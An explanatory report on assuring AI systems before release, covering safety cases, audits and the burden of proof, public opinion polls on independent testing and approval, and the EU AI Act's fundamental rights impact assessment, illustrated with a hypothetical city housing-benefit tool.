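# Assurance of AI systems before release: public demands, rights impact assessments and proof of safety

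## What it means to assure an AI system before release

Assuring an AI system means giving other people justified confidence in a claim about that system, through argument and evidence that they can examine for themselves. The idea is older than AI. Some regulators of nuclear power and railways require such an argument before they let anyone build or run a plant or a line. With AI, the practice ranges from a city official filling in a questionnaire on how a welfare tool might affect residents to a laboratory testing whether its newest model could help someone make a weapon. Companies also sell assurance as a service. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British market comprised more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024.

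### Claim, evidence and argument

*Systems and software engineering* (2025), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC and the engineers' association IEEE, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". By this definition, people can assure only a claim about a system, not the system itself. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a precisely defined property stays within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated conditions, with a stated degree of uncertainty. Evidence is data, such as the results of tests, inspections or simulations. The argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim and includes any assumptions it depends on.

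Suppose a city wants to buy a tool that reads applications for housing benefit and either approves them for payment or sends them to an investigator. The supplier's brochure describes the tool as accurate and fair. Nobody can check that, because the supplier doesn't say which applications it means or which groups the tool treats fairly relative to each other. A checkable claim would be that, during 2027, the tool will send to an investigator no more than 3 in 100 of the eligible applicants who use the city's online form, and that the rate for each nationality will be at most one percentage point above the overall rate.

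As evidence, the supplier runs the tool on 10,000 past applications whose outcomes the city has on file. The tool wrongly flags 2.1% of eligible applicants overall and 2.8% in the worst-affected group. The argument needs at least three assumptions: next year's applicants will resemble past ones, staff will use the tool as the testers did, and the city's records correctly show who was eligible. If all three hold, the claim follows, within sampling error.

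The assumption about the files is the weak one. Suppose that investigators in past years wrongly refused eligible people of one nationality more often than others. The files list those people as ineligible, so a tool that repeats the investigators' mistake would be scored as correct. The test figures would be accurate, but the claim would be false. In ISO/IEC/IEEE terms, the argument would be valid, because its conclusion follows from its premises, but not sound, because one of those premises is false. Engineers call a specific reason for doubt like this one a defeater. The supplier can answer it, perhaps by having experienced caseworkers decide 500 of the old applications again without seeing the original outcomes, or can acknowledge that the doubt remains.

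### Who builds, who uses and who checks

The supplier in this example is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system or places it on the market. The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Its definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, include instructions for use, in which the provider tells the deployer what the system is for and how to use it properly.

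The split matters because each side knows things the other does not. The provider knows how it trained the tool and where the tool did badly in testing. The city knows that an applicant under investigation waits six weeks for money, and whether overworked caseworkers ever overrule the tool. A provider can therefore make a good case about error rates even though nobody has examined how the errors affect people.

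Checks also differ by the interests of whoever carries them out. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) calls a check first-party if the organisation behind the product does it, second-party if someone with a user's interest does it, such as a customer, and third-party if the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A check by a consultant whom the provider hires and controls is still first-party, so a review that a company calls "external" may be first-party too. Regulators are harder to classify. The standard counts regulators who protect consumers as second-party, since they represent users, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats testing by the British and US government AI institutes as third-party. From here on, "third party" has the broader meaning of any body that neither built the system nor uses it.

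A provider has the best access to its own system and often the most expertise, but it also wants to release the product. According to Brundage and colleagues, this leads to pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and to close-knit groups talking themselves out of their doubts. Outsiders don't have the same interest in release, but most of them can only send a model questions and read the replies, without seeing its inner workings, its training or the company's records. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. They placed the best practice of early 2026 on the lowest level. On the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which they judged neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

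### The main kinds of check

People use the names of pre-release checks loosely, and a company may call almost anything an audit. It helps to distinguish the checks by the question each is meant to answer.

An **evaluation** measures what a system can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. Running the benefits tool on 10,000 old applications is an evaluation. Someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough.

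An **audit** checks whether a system or an organisation meets stated criteria, and reports the result. The criteria have to exist first because, as ISO/IEC notes, an auditor would not otherwise know what information to collect. An auditor may look beyond the software, for example at who approved the release or whether the company keeps the records it promised to keep.

An **impact assessment** sets out whom a use of a system could harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Two kinds in EU law recur in later sections. Data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before high-risk processing of personal data. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) examines how a particular use of an AI system could harm people's rights, such as the right to equal treatment or social security.

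**Conformity assessment** checks whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems. An assessment can therefore find that a system does not comply. High-risk systems are those used for purposes the Act lists as risky, including hiring, credit scoring and welfare.

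**Certification** means, more narrowly, that an independent body has stated that the requirements are met. The standards call it a declaration if the provider makes that statement itself, and accreditation if the statement is about the certifying body's competence. ISO/IEC adds that none of these statements is by itself a legal guarantee.

A **safety case** gives the reasons to believe that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety case has to be about outcomes. A company could pass an audit against its own safety policy by following every step, but a safety case would also have to argue that following the policy keeps the risk acceptable, which is much harder. Google DeepMind's attempt, covered in a later section, has the full structure. The paper also reports that there is little empirical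 evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that critics say they create false confidence.

### What "safe" means

Engineers use "safe" in a weaker sense than the public, who take it to mean that a product will not hurt anybody. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after the safeguards are in place. Because the public may read "safe" as a promise that no harm will occur, the guide advises using another word wherever possible, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

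The judgement also holds only for a stated use, which covers the intended use and what the guide calls reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is misuse that anyone familiar with how people behave could predict. If the city's caseworkers will obviously come to treat a flag as a refusal, the supplier cannot dismiss that as improper use.

Some industries set numerical limits on tolerable risk. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) cite the American rule that a reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. For AI they suggest, only as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the risk that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. They don't specify a time period for that limit, so a developer could not yet tell what it had to show. Buhl and colleagues sketch a more complete threshold, under which a risk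 is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million. It is unclear whether anyone could measure so small a probability for an AI model.

ISO/IEC's safety guide counts only injury to health and damage to property or the environment as harm. A family that wrongly loses its housing benefit because of its nationality has suffered discrimination, which is not on that list. A system can therefore be safe in the engineering sense and still violate people's rights, which is one reason rights assessments developed as a separate practice with their own methods.

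### What counts as proof

A demand to prove that an AI system is safe can mean very different things. The weakest form of proof is a completed questionnaire. If a city answers forty questions about its benefits tool, the form shows that somebody filled it in, but not necessarily that they thought about the questions. Statistical evidence, such as a supplier's test, is stronger. It supports a conclusion about error rates on cases like those in the sample, with a margin of error that depends on the sample's size. The strongest form is formal verification, in which mathematicians or software prove mathematically that a system, or a mathematical model of it, meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

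For the benefits tool, one might prove that changing only the nationality field never changes the result. That would hold for every possible application, which no amount of testing could establish. The tool could still discriminate, however, by using postcodes where most residents share a nationality. The proof shows that the tool meets its specification, but somebody still has to argue that the specification captures what people care about. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of any safety property for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

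Real cases combine these kinds of evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against adding pieces of evidence together without checking whether they share a weakness. If the supplier's test and the city's own pilot rely on the same faulty files, for example, their agreement adds very little assurance.

### The burden of proof

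Evidence often does not settle whether an AI system is safe. What happens then depends on who has the burden of proof. Either a regulator must show that the system is dangerous before stopping it, or the developer must show that the system is safe before releasing it.

Suppose that 100 systems come up for release, 90 of them acceptable and 10 dangerous. The evidence settles 70 cases correctly and leaves 30 open, of which 27 are acceptable and 3 dangerous. If the regulator must show danger, all 30 are released, including the 3 dangerous ones. If the developer must show safety, all 30 are blocked, including the 27 acceptable ones. So putting the burden on the regulator lets through harmful systems more often, and putting it on the developer blocks useful ones more often. In this example, the stricter rule does less damage overall if one dangerous release does more than nine times as much harm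 as one needless refusal. That is plausible for a reactor but unlikely for a spam filter. It is not obvious even for the benefits tool, since a city without the tool may pay everyone later.

Wasil and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to bear the burden of proof, as companies in other dangerous industries do. Buhl and colleagues build the same presumption into the safety case itself, treating a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. *Taking control* (2023) goes further and objects to company policies that allow ever larger models until a test finds a dangerous capability, because these policies reverse the burden of proof. The objection seems right about the policies but less so about the tests, since Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer could use such tests to argue that a model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried. The more important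 question is what a company does when the results are unclear or nobody has run the tests.

Developers who bear the burden of proving safety may be unable to meet it. *Taking control* concedes that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, and Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities. Where nobody can show that a system is safe, the rule works as a ban. *Taking control* accepts this consequence, but a legislator who expects the rule only to add some paperwork for industry would be underestimating its effect.

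The rule also affects what evidence gets produced. If a developer can be stopped only with proof of danger, it has little reason to look for danger. A developer that must show its system is safe will look, but it will also choose which results to present, so someone else has to be able to judge them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for developers to carry the burden of proof and for governments to build the capacity to check what developers tell them.

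### Four questions for every case

The cases in the following sections differ widely, including in their legal basis and how much mathematics they involve, but four questions make them comparable.

1. **What is the claim?** It may be that a tool's error rates stay within limits, that a deployer has considered people's rights, or that a model cannot help to build a weapon. Some procedures involve no clear claim at all, and then there is little for anyone to check.

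2. **Who must show it?** This may be the provider, the deployer or both. Sometimes nobody has to, and a critic must show the opposite.

3. **Who checks it?** The possibilities run from the author's own colleagues through a customer to a regulator or an independent auditor. What the checker may see, and who pays, matters as much as the name on the report.

4. **What happens if the showing fails?** The mildest consequence is publication, where outsiders can read the result and the release goes ahead. A stronger one is delay until the provider or deployer has fixed the problem, and the strongest is refusal. Buhl and colleagues describe a similar range for safety cases: a regulator could collect them purely for information, could make its approval a condition of a licence, or could use them after an accident to judge whether the developer was negligent. Authorities can also act after release.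 The AI Act distinguishes the withdrawal of a system, which keeps it from reaching the market, from a recall, which takes it back from deployers or disables it.

The fourth answer can change how useful the other three are. Suppose the city must assess its benefits tool and publish the result, but may switch the tool on regardless. Applicants then depend on a journalist, a councillor or a court to read the assessment and act on it. If a regulator must approve the assessment first, the city has a reason to find the fault in its old files before anyone loses their rent money.

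## What people ask for in opinion polls

In nearly every poll on the subject, most people want somebody to check powerful AI systems before companies release them. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* is an early example from October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted a summit on AI safety. The pollster Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries. Most respondents in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe, from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. Somewhat fewer supported having a government-backed institute evaluate such systems, from 51% in Japan to 65% in Italy.

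Pollsters have since asked about more specific rules, mostly in the United States, where support for regulation is still growing. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. The rules in these polls differ in how much they let a company do while the evidence is unclear. They range from making companies publish their test results to, at the strictest, forbidding them to build a system until someone has shown that it is safe.

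### Publication and independent tests

The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, at its own expense. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported requiring review of those systems by independent evaluators before deployment. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans supported independent review.

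These two rules are very different for a company. Publishing a report takes little extra work once the company has run the test, but an outside review requires it to give outsiders access to an unreleased product and wait for their verdict. The identical support suggests that many respondents were endorsing caution in general rather than comparing the two rules. Neither rule would necessarily stop a release, even if the results were alarming.

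In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, asked Americans who should test AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to test its own systems. Respondents could evidently pick more than one answer, since the shares total well over 100%.

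Distrust of government and AI companies probably explains much of this preference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey, compared with a global average of 54%. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought that the rules AI companies propose for their own industry are mainly meant to protect the public. However, most of the outsiders the public prefers have little access to the systems they would be checking.

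Republican voters, whose party is usually warier of regulation, give similar answers. Morning Consult surveyed 750 of them on 8–10 May 2026 for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% said the law should require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. Another 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards.

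### Tests by the government

The AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls and research for policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. When asked to choose between two approaches, 65% of respondents wanted to require companies to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Another 22% wanted to leave participation up to the companies, which is roughly how the US testing programme covered in a later section works.

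In Britain, the non-profit ControlAI, which campaigns for restrictions on the most powerful AI, had YouGov survey 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute, and 74% supported turning the institute into a regulator. At the time, the institute already tested some models but, according to TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, could not make companies change them.

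### Approval before release

Support falls only slightly when the government could block or delay a release. In Verasight's survey, 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk". Of the Republican voters ARI polled, 81% would let it delay a release if national security experts had determined that the system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. In both questions, the danger has already been found. The burden of proof stays with the government, and neither question covers a dispute between the company and the government over whether there is any danger.

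An approval rule would require a company to get permission even if nobody had found anything wrong. AIPI asked 1,228 Americans about such a rule in January 2025. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% chose mandatory safety standards together with approval by a government board, which would certify that the company had properly accounted for extreme risks. Only 7% chose no regulation. Because the 73% chose an option that combined standards with board approval, the figure does not show how many of them wanted the standards and only accepted the board.

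ARI tried to separate review from approval in its poll, with little success. Half of the Republican voters it polled wanted AI models to go through a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for new medicines. Another 41% said the government must approve AI systems as safe and secure before release. But the FDA can refuse to approve a medicine, so the first option arguably includes the second. A reader could therefore reasonably put support for licensing at either 41% or 91%.

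### No release, or no development, without proof

A law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release had the most support among YouGov's British respondents, at 87%. An American survey found similar support. For Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), the Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 people in September 2025 whether AI companies should have to prove a system safe before releasing it to the public, and 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure.

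A rule against development goes further than a rule against release, because it would stop a company from building the system even to study it. Fewer people want such a rule. In Britain, 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, compared with 87% who supported requiring proof of safety before release.

The best-known demand of this kind is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on extreme risks from technology. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. They include five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve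 Wozniak, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

Under the statement, scientists as a group would judge whether a project was safe, but no particular body would decide when they had reached a consensus. The second condition makes public opinion part of the test, so if a government adopted the statement as law, polls could become evidence for or against lifting the ban.

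*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a short explanation of the terms. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, while 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. In the result that received the most attention, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until there is proof that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

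Transformer reports that 34% of respondents wanted superintelligence confirmed safe before it was developed, while 30% said it should never be developed. Fortune (2025) combined the two answers, reporting that all 64% wanted to wait until superintelligence was "provably safe and controllable", though no proof would be enough for almost half of them. Views on "expert-level" AI, a less powerful kind, were more conditional, with 40% wanting a halt until developers could show it to be safe and 17% wanting a permanent ban.

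Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative offered. In a June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute described a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, which would end once research had proved that they would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the first result as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

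### What happens when the question gets harder

People tend to agree with statements an interviewer puts to them, especially on subjects they have not thought much about, so agree-or-disagree questions usually overstate support. AIPI's June survey included three such questions, and they produced its three highest levels of support, between 82% and 86%. The most popular proposal was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which is hard to oppose when respondents are not told how it would work or what it would cost.

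In three of the surveys, the same people also answered a harder question on a related point.

| Survey | Easier question | Support | Harder question | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | The government may block a system found to pose a risk | 81% | The government has the final say when it and a company disagree about safety | 49% |
| Demand Progress | Companies must prove safety before release | 76% | More government oversight, even if AI progress is slower | 54% |
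| AI Policy Institute | No AI smarter than humans until companies can demonstrate control | 82% | A ban on more powerful systems until research proves them safe, instead of mandatory safety measures | 21% |

The gaps do not measure bias exactly, because the questions in each pair differ in substance as well as difficulty. AIPI's ban, for example, would cover any system more powerful than today's, whether or not it was smarter than a human. In the other two surveys, much of the drop in support reflected indecision. Verasight offered no "not sure" option when it asked about blocking a release, but when it asked who should have the final say, 35% chose "not sure" and only 15% sided with the companies. In the Demand Progress survey, 23% were unsure and another 23% preferred faster progress.

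Gallup also mentioned slower development as a drawback, and found much more support. In its survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9% wanted speed even if it meant fewer rules. The difference from Demand Progress may come from the word "maintain", which suggests keeping a protection people already have, and from the addition of data security, which is popular in its own right. In the same Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Vigers and Lall note that the survey did not explore which rules people wanted to keep.

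People seem more divided when AI safety is weighed against competition with China. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) describes a survey that asked Donald Trump's voters to choose between safe, well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster, and beating China with fewer safeguards. Those who identified with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. These figures come from an unsigned repost of a news story, so they deserve less weight than the rest.

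AIPI's claim that most of its policy questions presented each option with the best objection to it is only partly true. Its largest majority, 78% for mandatory safety measures against 8% for no regulation, came from a question that gave no argument against either policy. The wording was also lopsided, mentioning the prevention of bioweapons under one option and leaving all responsibility with users under the other.

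Some of AIPI's other questions give both sides. In one, AIPI told respondents that federal testing for national security risks could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. Support was 59%, with 23% opposed. In another, it warned that a bill requiring safety tests before release would slow innovation and give the government too much control, and 71% still supported the bill. Counterarguments may lower support somewhat, but they do not come close to reversing it. However, a phrase like "slow innovation" is very vague, and AIPI did not ask whether people would accept a specific drawback, such as a two-year wait for a system that helps doctors diagnose cancer.

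An Australian survey shows how a follow-up question can make opinion look stricter. Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 adults between 20 and 28 January 2026 for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report hosted by the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation. Given three options, 53% chose a balanced approach that protects people but still allows innovation, 36% chose strict rules even if they slow innovation, and 5% chose minimal rules. The pollster then asked those who chose the balanced approach which way they leaned. The report's combined figure of 69% for strict rules includes the third of the sample who leaned that way only when asked this second question. The share who chose strict rules at first rose from 28% in August 2025 to 36%, which is better evidence that Australians now want tougher regulation than before.

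### Sponsors and samples

ControlAI, ARI, Demand Progress, the Safe AI Campaign and the Future of Life Institute all want governments to do more about AI, and each chose which poll questions to pay for. ARI published its results in a press release, which Rocco, in *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals*, presented as evidence that voters are aligned with the president. One of ARI's questions offered a choice between letting "the private sector cook" and making sure "that things stay safe", and 12% chose the first option, a surprisingly high share given the wording.

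In another question, ARI told Republicans that President Trump was considering federal tests of advanced AI, then asked whether they approved. About 76% did. AIPI asked about similar tests without naming Trump and included the objections, and 65% of Republicans supported the tests. The two surveys differed in several ways, but an experiment by Verasight suggests that a politician's name alone can change support. Verasight asked about a plan to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that the plan came from the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. Among Republicans, 48% of those told about Sanders supported the plan, compared with 59% of those who weren't.

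Sponsorship cannot explain the overall pattern, because pollsters without a campaign behind them get similar answers. In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters picked at random from a national voter file, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, and 19% put innovation first (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

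Sampling is a smaller concern than wording. AIPI used online panels that anyone can join, and its 4.2-point margin of error does not account for any differences between these volunteers and other voters. Gallup recruits its panel at random by telephone and post, which is more expensive but, as Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) explains, usually gives better data. Large majorities supported rules in both types of panel, so the choice of panel is unlikely to explain the result.

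### Opinions after hearing both sides

Researchers at the University of Maryland gave people arguments for and against regulating AI programs that make decisions, then asked whether they supported each proposal. The most important proposal would require these programs to pass a government test before use. Each argument against regulation, such as the claim that so much caution will hurt innovation, convinced between 59% and 69% of respondents. Each argument in favour convinced between 77% and 84%, so at least 36% must have found both arguments in any opposing pair convincing. In the end, 79% supported the test.

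This exercise is less intensive than a citizens' jury, whose members question experts and argue with each other, often over several days. But the result is close to those of ordinary polls, so people seem to support testing even after hearing the objections. The test would look for security vulnerabilities, biased decisions and violations of existing regulations, whereas most of the polls above ask about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control and leave out discrimination.

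When surveys ask about specific uses of AI, people raise concerns about overreliance and accountability more than catastrophe. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), a British survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that nine in ten adults thought AI broadly beneficial for detecting cancer, but 56% worried about relying on it too heavily in place of professional judgement, and 47% about how to know who is responsible for mistakes. In late 2024 NatCen, which recruits its British panel at random, found that many people wanted humans to remain accountable for decisions made with AI, especially in justice and welfare.

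Poll sponsors tend to find strong support for testing AI for the harms they care about. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 88% of voters want tests for national security and 87% want tests for effects on children and families. The Internet Watch Foundation, which fights the spread of child sexual abuse material, polled British adults and found that four in five wanted mandatory testing of products for AI-related harms before release (Figueiredo 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*). A regulator cannot use figures like these to decide which harm to test for first.

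The order of people's worries about AI depends on how the pollster asks about them. When Talbot Mills asked Australians to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words, 10% mentioned loss of control and only 2% mentioned bias or unfair decisions. When it read out a list, 81% were concerned about unreliable or biased outputs and 68% about AI becoming conscious and escaping human control. The items on the list don't exactly match the spontaneous answers, but neither question is enough to show whether the public cares more about catastrophe or about fairness.

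### A direction without a standard

The polls are a fairly reliable guide for legislators to the direction of public opinion. Most people, in both main American parties and in several other countries, want compulsory checks before AI systems are released, and they don't want the company alone to do the checking. They still hold this view when pollsters mention slower progress and present the opposing arguments fairly. Support for a government veto is also broad, but it is weaker when respondents have the option to say they are unsure.

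The polls show much less clearly what the check should require, because none of these questions defines "safe" or "prove". If "safe" means that no harm will ever occur, no AI system could pass. Some of the 87% of Britons who want proof before release may have meant that, while others may have meant good test results. A better questionnaire might not settle the matter. Only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan, yet after a one-sentence description 57% judged that the institute would be effective. People can sensibly want an inspector without knowing what the inspector should measure. If Parliament passed the law that YouGov described, somebody would still have to decide what chance of disaster is acceptable.

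## The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score borrowers, and life and health insurers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using a high-risk system. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, and the European Commission is still consulting on the form they will all have to fill in.

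The Act is mainly a product-safety law, so most of its duties fall on the company that makes the product, but the FRIA is a duty of deployers. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces it to the European Parliament, which added it to the draft law, and to older assessments of human rights and data protection. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, deployers have this duty because risks also come from how people use a system, and because deployers know the setting and the people affected better than the provider does (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*).

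### Which deployers must do one

The current text of the article appears in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*. Public bodies and private providers of public services, such as education, healthcare or housing, must assess nearly every use on the Act's high-risk list. Other companies must do so only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The article does not cover AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, or systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

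These boundaries produce some odd results. A public hospital that uses AI to sort job applications must assess the tool, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool need not, although a biased tool would do the same harm to applicants. The requirement covers health insurers but not car insurers. Providers can also remove a system from the high-risk category by documenting that it poses no significant risk, which frees its deployers from doing an FRIA. The Act does not allow this for systems that profile individuals, which should keep most credit scoring in the high-risk category.

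The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay narrows the scope further, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Omnibus's recitals extend this exemption to later copies of the same unchanged model. A bank could therefore apparently buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and never have to assess it, provided that the first copy went on sale before the deadline.

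The rules for older systems are stricter for public authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, however old the system is. A city that bought its housing-benefit tool in 2027 could still use it without an assessment for more than two and a half years after the duty begins.

### What the deployer must write down

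Article 27 lists six points. The right-hand column below shows how the city with the housing-benefit tool might answer them.

| Point | What the deployer must describe | What the city might write |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The work processes in which it will use the system | The tool reads each online application and either approves it or sends it to an investigator |
| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Every working day for three years, on about 400 applications a week |
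| (c) | The kinds of people and groups likely to feel the effects | Applicants, their children, and nationalities that investigators wrongly refused more often in the past |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those people, given what the provider has disclosed | An eligible family waits six weeks for money and falls behind on rent |
| (e) | How people will oversee the system, following the provider's instructions | A caseworker reviews every flag within two days and can overrule it |
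| (f) | What it will do if the harm occurs, including internal responsibilities and complaints | A named manager can suspend the tool, and applicants can complain by phone |

Most of these points require only description, and point (d) is the only one that requires much analysis. The article does not explain how to rate a risk. The Catalan method, described in the next section, is meant to fill that gap. Point (f) covers what to do once harm has occurred, so a deployer could answer it fully without taking any step to prevent the harm. The article also does not require the deployer to consider whether it needs the system at all, or how much risk would be too much.

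A city could therefore write that its tool will probably flag one nationality more than others, describe its complaints procedure, and have covered all six points. Equality law would still forbid the discrimination, but a complete FRIA is evidence only that the deployer has considered who could be hurt and how it would respond, not that the use respects people's rights.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. After that, the deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six points has changed. The law sets no fixed date for a review, so a city that never checks its flag rates may not notice a change that calls for an update.

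In similar cases the deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This makes sense when a city extends a tool from one district to the next. Adopting the provider's assessment unchanged is harder to justify, since the law gave deployers the task because they know things the provider does not.

### Notification without approval

After finishing the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and send it the completed form. The authority does not approve the assessment. Article 27 sets no waiting period and does not require the authority to reply, so the city could send the form and start using the tool the same day. Deployers may be exempt from notifying if the authority has allowed a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, such as public security.

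The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter on this point. If an organisation's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data, and the authority can forbid the processing. Article 27 contains no equivalent duty to consult or power to forbid, however serious the findings.

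The penalties for skipping a FRIA are also uncertain. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a list of breaches that includes deployers' general duties but not the FRIA duty in Article 27. Member states must set their own penalties for other infringements, so a bank that skips the assessment might face a heavy fine in one country and a warning in another.

Other public bodies may find problems that the market surveillance authority misses. Under the amended Act, bodies such as a national equality body can request documents from the authority when they need them for their work. The authority must then obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary, without undue delay. The Omnibus does not affect any power these bodies have under other laws to go directly to the deployer. An equality body, which has more expertise in rights, could therefore also read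 the completed form, though its staff would have to know there was something worth requesting.

### What the city needs from the supplier

Before the city gets its tool, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which covers data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among other things. This work also deals with rights. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a draft European standard on AI risk management that covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The provider examines the system for its general intended purpose, while the city examines one use on its own residents. Mantelero argues that the two assessments need to be integrated.

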